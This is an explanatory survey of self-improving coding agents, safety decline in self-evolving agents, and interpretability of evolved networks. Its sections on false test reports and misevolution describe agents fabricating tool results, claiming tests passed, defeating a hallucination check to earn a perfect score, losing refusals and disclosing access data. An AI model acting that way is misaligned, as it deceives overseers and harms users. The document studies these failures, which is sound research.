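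### One step of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started each run with a single simple agent. It was a Python program that gave a language model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The model that did the rewriting was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. The search repeated these steps for 80 iterations:

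1. **Choose a parent from the archive.** Agents that solve more tasks have a better chance, and so do agents with few children.
2. **Propose a change.** A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It then describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a programmer.
3. **Write the change.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
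4. **Test the child.** It tries ten coding tasks, and 50 more if it does well enough. In one of the two experiments, the strongest agents went on to a total of 200.
5. **Store the child.** It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30 per cent and has none gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one. This is the only reward for trying something new. The search has no behaviour description, and its tasks are a fixed list, so its explicit incentive is mostly a benchmark score.

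The agents could not edit the rule for choosing parents or how the archive worked. They ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with a time limit on each execution.

In the second step, the material that o1 read included the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, so a proposal could have put answers into the child's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and the changes and found no sign of this.

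### Gains, costs and failed children

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix reported problems in existing Python projects, often across several files. Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages, and most of the tasks need a solution in a single file. The researchers also ran weakened versions of the system to find out which parts mattered.

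| Version | SWE-bench (% solved) | Polyglot (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent does all the rewriting | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change handicapped every later agent. In the full system's run on SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, as one would expect if some changes lower the score at first but make later improvements possible.

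Self-modification made a smaller difference. When the starting agent did all the rewriting, scores rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. About 60 per cent of the gain therefore did not depend on agents getting better at rewriting.

The reported scores are also somewhat inflated. The best Polyglot agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 30.7 per cent of the whole benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Picking the highest of dozens of noisy scores tends to select a lucky agent. The result is repeatable, though, since three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

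One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. The comparison therefore matched the runs on iterations but not on spending. Either cheaper version might have narrowed the gap with twice the budget, although the gains without self-modification tapered off early.

The changes were ordinary engineering. The agents gained tools for viewing a few lines of a file and replacing a single passage. They also began to make several attempts at a task and use another model call to pick the best. A programmer can read such changes, which is an advantage over an evolved neural network. Many changes failed outright, and only 51.3 per cent of the child agents could still edit code.

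How much an evolved scaffold helps depends on the model inside it. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, the same model scored 35.6 per cent with the starting scaffold and 36.8 per cent with the evolved one. Zhang and colleagues treat both results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but the Polyglot gain is only 1.2 percentage points. They acknowledge that better models can use simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but expect harder work to still require tools and external memory.

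Later systems changed parts of the loop. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide its search, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on an overlap between its task, which is coding, and its method of improvement, which is rewriting code. An agent that becomes a better programmer may also become better at rewriting programs, but becoming a better poet will not have that effect. The system also relies on step 2. People wrote the instructions for that step with coding in mind, and no agent could change them.

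Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including its own code. The task agent started as a single call to a language model. The meta agent received the location of the code, the results of earlier tests, the number of iterations left and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

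The median score over five runs on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267. The general method came close to the original system, which was designed for coding and had reached 0.307 from a higher starting score.

Two other tasks had little to do with programming skill. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forwards, and in the final test they had to write one that would train the robot to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives medians of five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

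| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| The same, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
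| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent's reviewing improved, because much of it came from learning to give a valid answer. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, which Zhang and colleagues call a failure of the interface. Random guesses in the right format would be correct about half the time. The hand-made reviewer's 0.630 also lies inside the interval for hyperagents.

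In the robot task, nearly all the evolved agents wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. Hyperagents had a higher median than the hand-adapted system in both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The differences from the other versions were significant at the 5 per cent level. With five runs per method, the test used can reach that level only in its one-sided form, and only if one method scores higher in all five comparisons.

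The meta agents built some of the tools that a human researcher would want. One wrote a tracker that compared scores across generations. They also built a store of notes. One note recorded that the latest reviewer accepted 94 per cent of papers because the previous change had overcorrected, and the next edit set stricter grounds for rejection.

In the main experiments, people still fixed the tasks, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parent agents. In early tests, Zhang and colleagues let some agents edit the parent-selection rule. The agents' rules beat random selection but did not match the hand-designed one, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*.

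Zhang and colleagues ran all generated code in containers with limited memory, computing power and time, and no general access to outside networks. They logged every prompt, tool call and code change. They also hid the final test tasks from the agents, which they say prevents direct leaks but does not stop an agent from gaming the scores used during training. They warn that such systems may change faster than people can audit them, and that these safeguards may become strained as the systems grow more capable.

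They nevertheless propose letting future hyperagents edit the evaluation and the choice of parents, though they accept that keeping both fixed makes the system safer. This would be a much larger step than making the meta agent editable, because the evaluation and the choice of parents are the explicit incentive. An agent that could edit them would choose what the search selects for, and the designer would control only the sandbox and the off switch.

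### How much of the improvement is recursive

A system can improve repeatedly without improving recursively. Recursive improvement requires that a gain make the system better at producing later gains, and even that does not imply acceleration. Suppose the first generation gains g points and each later generation gains r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the total gain approaches

g + gr + gr² + … = g/(1 − r).

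With g = 10 and r = 0.5, the system gains 20 points and then levels off. This can happen even if each generation has a better improver than the last, because the remaining problems may get harder faster than the improver gets better. The gains would continue without limit only if r stayed at 1 or above.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether hyperagents had become better improvers. They took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, froze them, and gave them a new job, producing agents to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Their measure was

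imp@50 = test score of the best of 50 new agents − test score of the starting agent.

The original meta agent had a median imp@50 of 0.0, and the evolved meta agents had 0.630. The researchers transferred each half of the program separately to find out which was responsible for the improvement. The evolved meta agent alone gave 0.620, and the evolved task agent alone gave 0.100. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gave 0.0.

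This is good evidence that a search can evolve a better improver and that the improvement carries over to an unfamiliar task. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because here too the starting agent scored zero by giving answers in the wrong format. Some of the 0.630 comes from noticing and fixing that fault, which the original meta agent mostly failed to do in 50 attempts.

The advantage also shrank when the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 iterations, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. Starting with a good hand-made grader better shows what the method adds to existing work. The search raised that grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

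Neither paper shows that r is above 1. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, because the benchmarks were finite, the models were frozen, and the tasks and evaluation were fixed. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a test of acceleration would need tasks that keep getting harder. It would also have to compare gains per unit of computation across generations.

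The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a preprint of September 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about the wider field. Existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but the evidence does not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. The survey identifies the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and a lack of independent validation as the main constraints. Predictions of runaway improvement therefore extrapolate well beyond these experiments, though the experiments don't rule it out, since none let a system retrain its own model.

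### False reports of tests

When the record of earlier tool use grew very long, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, although no tool had run. This is a serious fault in a system that relies on testing. In one case, the model wrote that six tests had passed and concluded that the problem was fixed.

This fault came from the underlying model, not from evolution. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations to look for a fix. They scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding false reports and up to one more for using real tools in every model call, so a perfect average was 2.

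One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the records of real tool use and tried several remedies, including deleting made-up tool results from the model's text. The scaffold could intercept false reports even though the model's weights, and presumably its tendency to write them, had not changed.

Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, one of which defeated the check for false reports without solving the problem. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification. Such gaming was more common when the code was not hidden.

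Hiding the code makes an agent less likely to target the check, but a change can still break the check, so here too the evaluator has to be independent of the agent.

Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports similar problems over two years of building such systems, including self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints. The company gives no figures, so it is unclear how common these failures are.

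### Whether safety declines as agents change

A coding benchmark measures how well an agent solves tasks but doesn't measure whether it still refuses harmful requests. The agent can therefore come to refuse fewer of them without lowering its score. The same concern applies to more limited systems that save lessons from past work, write tools for later use or reorder their model calls.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls harmful changes that arise in this way *misevolution*. The researchers compared agents before and after several kinds of change. In a memory test, a coding agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench and summarised what had worked. In a workflow test, the researchers ran 20 iterations of a search for better ways to organise an agent's model calls on short programming problems. They then gave both agents a separate set of requests for harmful code.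 The last column shows the results after the researchers added a reminder, which told the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to consider safety when choosing an answer.

| Change | Response to harmful requests | Before (%) | After (%) | After, with a reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
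| Workflow | Refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The declines are large, but they need not mean that the agents acquired worse goals. The evolved workflow made three separate attempts at each request and then selected one, and the selection favoured detailed answers. If the attempts were independent and the selector always preferred compliance to refusal, the refusal rate would fall from 36.3 per cent to

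0.363³ ≈ 4.8 per cent,

which is close to the measured 5.6. Attempts by one model at one request are not fully independent, so the match is partly luck. It does show that an innocent-looking step can remove most refusals while the model stays exactly the same.

The memory result is harder to explain because the comparison agent had no memory. Any difference between the two could come from the lessons or from filling the model's input with text about coding.

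In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback, such as giving refunds that weren't owed. Models that read these histories took the shortcut in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, while models without them never did. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the test measures how strongly bad memories can affect an agent's behaviour, not how often agents acquire them.

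They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which the agent built its own memory. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, so a safety check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The behaviour then deteriorated abruptly. In the ten rounds before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

Training the model itself also reduced safety. Shao and colleagues tested models from Absolute Zero, which learn from programming problems they invent, and found that all of them had become less safe, even when the invented problems contained nothing harmful. For one 7-billion-parameter model, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

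The tests of tools were less conclusive. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of 25 cases that invited them to reuse a tool they had written earlier. A high rate of unsafe code is a problem whether or not the agents had become less safe. But the study did not report how often the same models made similar mistakes without a stored tool, so the figure does not measure a decline in safety.

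Two later studies also compare agents with and without accumulated experience. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) follows up on the memory and tool experiments. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) keeps the model fixed while agents store experience. In its household tests, that experience comes only from harmless tasks.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the skills that agents save can carry unsafe behaviour into a new session. It used 525 tasks in 25 episodes. In each episode, the agent received malicious requests alternating with related harmless ones. The researchers then cleared the session but kept the saved skills, and gave the agent three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe procedures into their skills, and 15 repeated the harm in the new session, so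 harm can continue after the request that caused it is gone. Because the episodes included malicious requests, the study does not show that ordinary work would have the same effect.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt to isolate the cause. They object that earlier before-and-after comparisons showed an overall decline but could not tie particular failures to particular updates. They paired each self-changing agent with a copy that could not change itself. Both worked as personal assistants for a fictional user whose emails, calendar, finances and other records filled 89 files.

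The benchmark has 48 sequences. Each starts with tasks that encourage the agent to update itself and ends with safety tests during which updates are switched off. In one example, an agent adopted a useful rule after feedback on an early task, but later applied it too broadly and disclosed access information that its twin withheld. The researchers ran the comparison with three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and allowed changes to the agent's instructions, memory handling or tools. The self-changing agents completed more of the later tasks than their twins in all but one combination of model and type of change, but in every combination they had safety failures that their twins did not.

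These failures show that harmless-looking updates can cause harm, but they do not show how often this happens. Das and colleagues kept only safety tests that the unchanging agent had passed, and then revised the tests in search of ones that the changing agent would fail. Suppose both agents failed any test at random 10 per cent of the time. In each attempt, the chance that only the changing agent fails would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so five attempts would find such a case with probability

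1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38 per cent,

even though the two agents were equally safe. To guard against this, a language model judged whether each failure could be traced to a stored update. That judge was Kimi K2.5, which was also one of the three models under test. A search in the opposite direction, for cases where an update had made the agent safer than its twin, would give a better idea of the overall effect.

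Useful abilities can decline in the same way. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a workflow that became bloated as it evolved on complex tasks and got worse at simple tasks it had already mastered. In another test, agents steadily got worse at algebra as they learned skills in new subjects. Some of the decline in safety may therefore be ordinary forgetting, in which agents tend to lose abilities that their current tasks don't use.

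If so, an operator can treat refusals like any other ability worth keeping, by testing them after every update and going back to an earlier version when they weaken. Mao and colleagues propose also checking each skill when the agent writes it and again when a later task retrieves it. The second check is needed because a skill that was harmless in the task that produced it can be harmful in a later one.

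## Finding out what an evolved neural network has learned

Testing an agent after each update shows how it behaves in the tested cases. Explaining that behavior, or guessing what the agent will do in other cases, requires looking inside it. This is hard with an evolved neural network, which has no readable code, often has an unfamiliar layout, and may depend on effects that no diagram of it would show.

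### A circuit that used more than its wiring

The best-known example of such hidden effects is an evolved circuit that distinguished between electrical tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz. It had to output a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Thompson evolved it on a chip made of small reconfigurable cells. Each cell combines signals from its four neighbours and passes on the result. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits specified the configuration of those 100 cells.

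Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock to time the signals, but Thompson provided none. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones vary. He tested every candidate circuit on the real chip for about five seconds and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

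To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson first removed from its diagram every cell and wire that had no connected path to the output, which left about half of them. A program then repeatedly picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and undid the change if the circuit's performance dropped. Only 32 cells turned out to matter, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of these unconnected cells severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though none of its neighbours used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected others through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

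Thompson had a complete description of his evolved circuit but could not fully explain how it worked. Cells meant for digital logic behaved as analogue components, and the circuit made use of that. Ray did not have this problem with Tierra, because his programs ran on a simulated machine whose instructions had fixed meanings.

Thompson argues that engineers can understand their designs because they divide a system into parts, limit how the parts interact, and repeat this at each level. Without such limits, a designer would have to solve equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon. An evolutionary search only measures the result, so it does not need these equations, and nothing in the process keeps the result simple enough to analyse.

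The freezing program also missed some small effects. Freezing any one of certain cells made too little difference for the program to detect, but freezing all of them together clearly harmed performance. Suppose each of ten changes lowers performance by 0.1 per cent, and a program can detect only drops of at least 0.5 per cent. If it compares each result with the previous one, it will accept all ten changes, which together lower performance by 1 per cent. Thompson dealt with these cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

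Testing combinations of parts would catch more interactions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred cells form 4,950 pairs, which would take about seven hours to test at five seconds each. At that speed, testing every pair in a network with a million parts would take nearly 80,000 years.

The circuit's dependence on its surroundings was limited. It worked perfectly across the 10 °C temperature range in which it evolved, and less well outside it. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, but another circuit in the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that no circuit could succeed by relying on the peculiarities of one chip. This might also make circuits easier to explain, because they could use only effects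 that all the chips share.

A neural network in a simulation can exploit faults in the simulator, though not stray electrical effects. The soft robots that sank into the ground exploited such a fault. Anyone explaining such an agent therefore has to study the simulator as well as the network.

### Explaining fourteen neurons

Randall Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), shows how far a patient analysis can get. His simulated agent moves left and right while objects fall towards it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It has seven distance sensors, each connected to a sensory neuron, as well as five neurons in the middle and two that drive its motors. Each neuron's state s changes over time according to

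τᵢ × dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(sⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ,

where w stands for the connection strengths, θ for each neuron's bias, I for input from a sensor, and σ for a curve that keeps outputs between 0 and 1. The time constant τ sets how slowly a neuron responds. (In Beer's model, the sensory neurons' outputs also have an adjustable gain.) An evolutionary search chose these values, and the best agent scored 97 per cent on 10,000 random trials.

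Beer first studied only the agent's behavior. The agent moves under an object and then scans back and forth across it. To find out which features matter, he gave it objects with every combination of the three visible corners that distinguish a diamond from a circle. A single corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid an object, but the corner facing the agent made little difference, so the agent was responding mainly to width.

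He also switched circles to diamonds, and vice versa, at different moments during the fall. The agent became committed to catching or avoiding the object and then uncommitted again, several times, so it did not decide at any single moment.

Beer then mapped the horizontal speed that the agent would settle at if an object stayed in one place. For circles, the map has regions that steer the agent towards the object and a central region where it would stop. The map for diamonds has larger regions that steer it away. Because the neurons respond with a delay, the agent overshoots the centre and scans across a circle several times before it stops.

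Beer still had to explain why the agent stops on its last scan and not earlier. He traced this to one connection, through which neuron 12 shuts off neuron 9 and ends the movement. If that was right, removing the connection at just that moment should make the agent miss the circle. When he removed it, the agent scanned past the circle and then avoided it. This is much better evidence than a plausible description of the network, because he predicted the result from his explanation before observing it.

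Tests on still objects would have been misleading. When Beer held objects motionless very close to the agent, it centred the diamond and avoided the circle, the opposite of what it does when they fall. He concludes that the network alone does not distinguish the shapes. The distinction arises over time as the network, body and falling object interact. The agent doesn't seem to need a circle detector, so an overseer who searched for one might not find one.

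The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the analysis a "tour de force" and a concrete example of the understanding this approach can realistically offer. The analysis takes 35 journal pages to cover one agent with 14 neurons and 70 connections, and still leaves out one of the middle neurons. Removing that neuron hardly affected how often the agent avoided diamonds, but lowered its success with circles from 95 to 89 per cent. Seven of Beer's 14 evolutionary runs on this task produced agents that averaged above 90 per cent, and he left open whether the others work the same way.

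Later researchers have applied similar methods to more circuits. *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents* (2023) identifies 26 evolved circuits that reliably keep up an interaction with a partner. When the researchers paired agents with different circuits, performance varied, and genetic similarity did not predict it. An explanation of one agent may therefore not hold for genetically similar agents, or for the same agent with a new partner.

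### Reading the internal states of larger agents

Researchers can't feasibly apply Beer's method to large networks, so they usually look for particular pieces of information in them instead. DeepMind did this in 2021 with agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world where it later trained the agent AdA. A program generated XLand's games by combining simple goals, such as standing near a certain object or keeping an opponent away from it, with different landscapes and players. The last generation of agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

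These agents learned by reinforcement learning, while a population method copied the more successful ones and adjusted their training settings, so they were not strictly products of evolution. The program also filtered out games that were too easy or too hard, much as POET filters its courses. The agents earned at least some reward on nearly all the games held out of training, which included versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. They often experimented, moving objects around until they reached a rewarding arrangement.

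The DeepMind team also mapped the agents' internal activity and found patterns that corresponded to situations such as having achieved the current goal. This shows that the network contains the information, but the information may have no effect on what the agent does. Beer could settle such questions by removing a connection at a chosen moment. In a large network, an experimenter would have to change the pattern itself and check whether the agent then behaves as if it had reached its goal.

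Testing agents on held-out games has a similar limitation. Success on many of these games shows that an agent has learned something general, but it doesn't show which method the agent uses, because agents with quite different methods can get the same score.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks can produce the same output in different ways. Visitors to Picbreeder bred networks that draw pictures by choosing the pictures they liked. The paper compares these networks with others trained to draw the same pictures. It hypothesizes that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce a *fractured entangled representation*. A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea through several separate mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent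 interfere with each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which each idea appears once and separate features stay separate.

A simple example shows how two such networks can behave identically. Suppose that a network has to give the same output on the left and right of a picture, where x is the horizontal distance from the middle. It could calculate the size of x once and use it for both sides:

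output = w × |x|.

Or it could handle each side separately:

output = a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x).

If w, a and b are all 1, the two networks agree everywhere. The difference appears only when someone changes a connection.

| Network | Output at x = 0.5 | Output at x = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Either network, unchanged | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared calculation, w raised to 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Separate calculations, a raised to 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

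The shared calculation stays symmetrical for any value of w, but the separate calculations are symmetrical only while a and b happen to be equal.

Picbreeder's networks are useful for studying what evolved networks have learned because their only inputs describe a point's position. An experimenter can therefore show any neuron's activity over all possible inputs as a picture. This is impossible with an agent, because even POET's small walker has 24 inputs, and trying ten values of each would mean testing 10²⁴ combinations.

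Kumar and colleagues studied three of the site's pictures: the skull, a butterfly and an apple. They tried to train a network with the skull's irregular evolved layout by gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce the error. The training got stuck, so they converted each evolved network into an equivalent one with regular layers. For each picture, they then gave the layered network new random connection strengths and trained it to match the colour of every pixel. After 100,000 steps, the trained skull looked the same as the original.

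The networks are very different inside. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the left and right halves do not match until the final layer, and many neurons show irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one connection at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, some connections controlled a recognisable feature, such as how wide the mouth opened or whether the skull winked. Changing any connection in the trained network distorted the whole picture. The results were similar for the other two pictures. For example, changing one connection in the evolved apple network swung the stem around and left the rest of the apple as it was. In the trained version, changing the apple's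 size also changed its stem.

The researchers chose which examples to print, but they say they tried to show both kinds of network at their best, and they published all the others. Because the evolved networks use a mixture of mathematical functions, some of which make symmetry easy to express, the researchers also trained ordinary networks with only one standard function. These were disorganised too. The trained skull network might still have been well organised, with its features spread across groups of neurons instead of matching single ones. To test this, the researchers changed groups of connections in random directions, which can reveal organisation however the features are spread. The evolved skull still changed in coherent ways, and the trained one still did not.

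### Whether open-ended search deserves the credit

These checks strongly suggest that the two kinds of network differ, but the cause is less clear. Kumar and colleagues' main explanation is the order in which features appear. Symmetry arose early among the skull's ancestors and a face-like pattern came later, so the skull inherited both. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process favored finding the symmetry first.

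They support this with Woolley and Stanley's experiment, in which Picbreeder's own software produced larger networks when it was given a target picture. The experiment kept the evolutionary algorithm and changed the goal, so it suggests that fixed objectives are part of the problem. But Woolley and Stanley measured only the networks' size, and a small network can still be hard to understand, as Thompson's 32 cells show.

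Picbreeder's visitors bred from the mutated pictures they liked, which may explain much of the result. If mutations to a network usually ruined its picture, visitors would have had little to choose from, and the network's line would probably have died out. The study's main test was to alter connections and look at the resulting picture, which is very close to what this process selected for. Gradient descent never selects for networks that still work when their connections are altered.

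Evolution may produce part of this effect without people. Thompson notes that evolutionary searches like his can favour circuits that mutations hardly affect. Such a circuit can be robust and still make no sense to an engineer. The coherent changes in the skull are therefore weaker evidence of interpretability than the match between single connections and features people would find useful, such as the mouth.

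*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI models that can judge images. One of the resulting pictures was a cruder skull. When the experimenters changed the connections in its network one at a time, the picture usually changed smoothly and still looked like a skull, unlike the picture from the network trained by gradient descent. But no connection cleanly controlled a feature such as the mouth or an eye. This suggests that open-ended breeding can make a network robust without human selectors, and that the match between its connections and human ideas may depend on human taste. However, the evidence comes from only one skull, and the experiment was not designed to separate the two effects.

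Gradient descent may also be less responsible for the difference than the comparison implies. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, but only in networks within a narrow range of depth and number of connections. The 2025 comparison used the same layered layout for both networks, but the evolved skull network originally used only 57 connections, while training could adjust every connection in the layered version. Some of the difference may therefore come from how densely the networks are connected. Kumar and colleagues say that gradient descent need not always cause the problem and that using it in a more open-ended way might avoid it.

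Another limit is that the trained networks saw only one picture each. Nothing in a single picture of a skull indicates that its mouth could open independently of its eyes. A network trained on thousands of skulls should be much more likely to represent the mouth separately, and Kumar and colleagues suggest testing this. They find it remarkable that the Picbreeder networks separated such features without many examples. However, the skull's evolution also drew on information about how pictures can vary, because visitors saw and rejected many mutants of its ancestors.

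Evidence from language models is less direct. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, in three trials of each. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues interpret GPT-3's error as a sign of fractured knowledge, but add that a later model could stop making it and still be fractured inside. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean that correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, which can only be tested by looking inside the network.

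Some studies of that kind do find collections of special rules. One network trained on moves in the board game Othello had learned many rules for particular positions instead of general rules of play. Such findings show that trained networks can be fractured, but not that an open-ended search would have produced a better network, because nobody in those studies evolved one for comparison.

Later papers have begun to examine whether the difference has practical consequences. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares Picbreeder networks with ones trained by gradient descent on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when a network learns a new one. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) recreates the comparison between the two butterfly networks. Both papers take their examples of good organisation from Picbreeder, so their evidence still comes from one website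 whose users chose pictures by eye. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the same problem in theoretical terms, as two networks that can match on every observation and still respond differently when someone intervenes.

Agents from POET or similar searches are not necessarily easy to understand. Kumar and colleagues mention POET as a possible inspiration for better training methods, but they did not examine its agents. POET trains its agents to score highly on each course, which is more like the conventional training in the paper's comparison than like breeding pictures. An experimenter could test its walkers in the same way as the skull, by changing one connection at a time and watching whether the stride changes in one respect or the walker falls over.

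### Making networks modular

A designer can also select directly for good organisation. Thompson put no pressure on his circuits to form separate parts, and he was not surprised that they didn't. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested whether penalising connections would make evolved networks *modular*, meaning divided into groups of neurons with many connections within groups and few between them.

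In one experiment, neural networks were evolved to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a small artificial retina. Some runs selected only for correct answers, while others also selected for lower connection costs. Including the connection cost made the networks much more modular, and many of them divided into one part for each side of the retina. These networks also performed better and adapted faster when the task changed.

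A common way to measure modularity compares the connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. For a network with L connections, it is

Q = the sum over all groups of [l/L − (d/2L)²],

where l is the number of connections inside a group and d is the total number of connection ends attached to its neurons. Suppose that a network has two groups with six connections inside each. With one connection between the groups, L is 13, d is 13 for each group, and Q is about 0.42. With eight connections between them, L and d are both 20 and Q falls to 0.1.

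The experiment suggests a way to make evolved networks easier to study that takes little effort, because a search can count connections automatically. An overseer could then examine one module at a time. But many tasks don't divide as obviously as the retina task, which has two natural halves. Modular wiring also doesn't guarantee that each module does something a person would recognise, since a module could be as tangled as Kumar's network trained to draw a skull.

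A connection cost would not have solved Thompson's problem either, because his unconnected cells influenced the circuit through routes that such a cost would not count. This is less of a worry in a simulated network, but parts of an agent can still affect each other through its body and surroundings. For example, what Beer's agent sees next depends on how it has just moved.

### Automatic interpretability

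Open-ended searches can produce new networks much faster than anyone could write a 35-page analysis of each. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore proposed in 2020 that researchers look for ways to understand new architectures automatically. Common methods at the time included reducing a network's activity to a few dimensions, estimating how much each neuron contributed to a decision, and finding the inputs that activate it most. Ecoffet and colleagues admitted that interpretability is too poorly defined to treat as an ordinary machine-learning problem. As a more immediate step, they suggested trying existing methods on agents from current open-ended searches to find out where the methods fail.

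Researchers have since automated parts of the work for language models. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a description of every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. OpenAI tested each description by using it to predict when the neuron would be active. Only about 1,000 of roughly 300,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect match.

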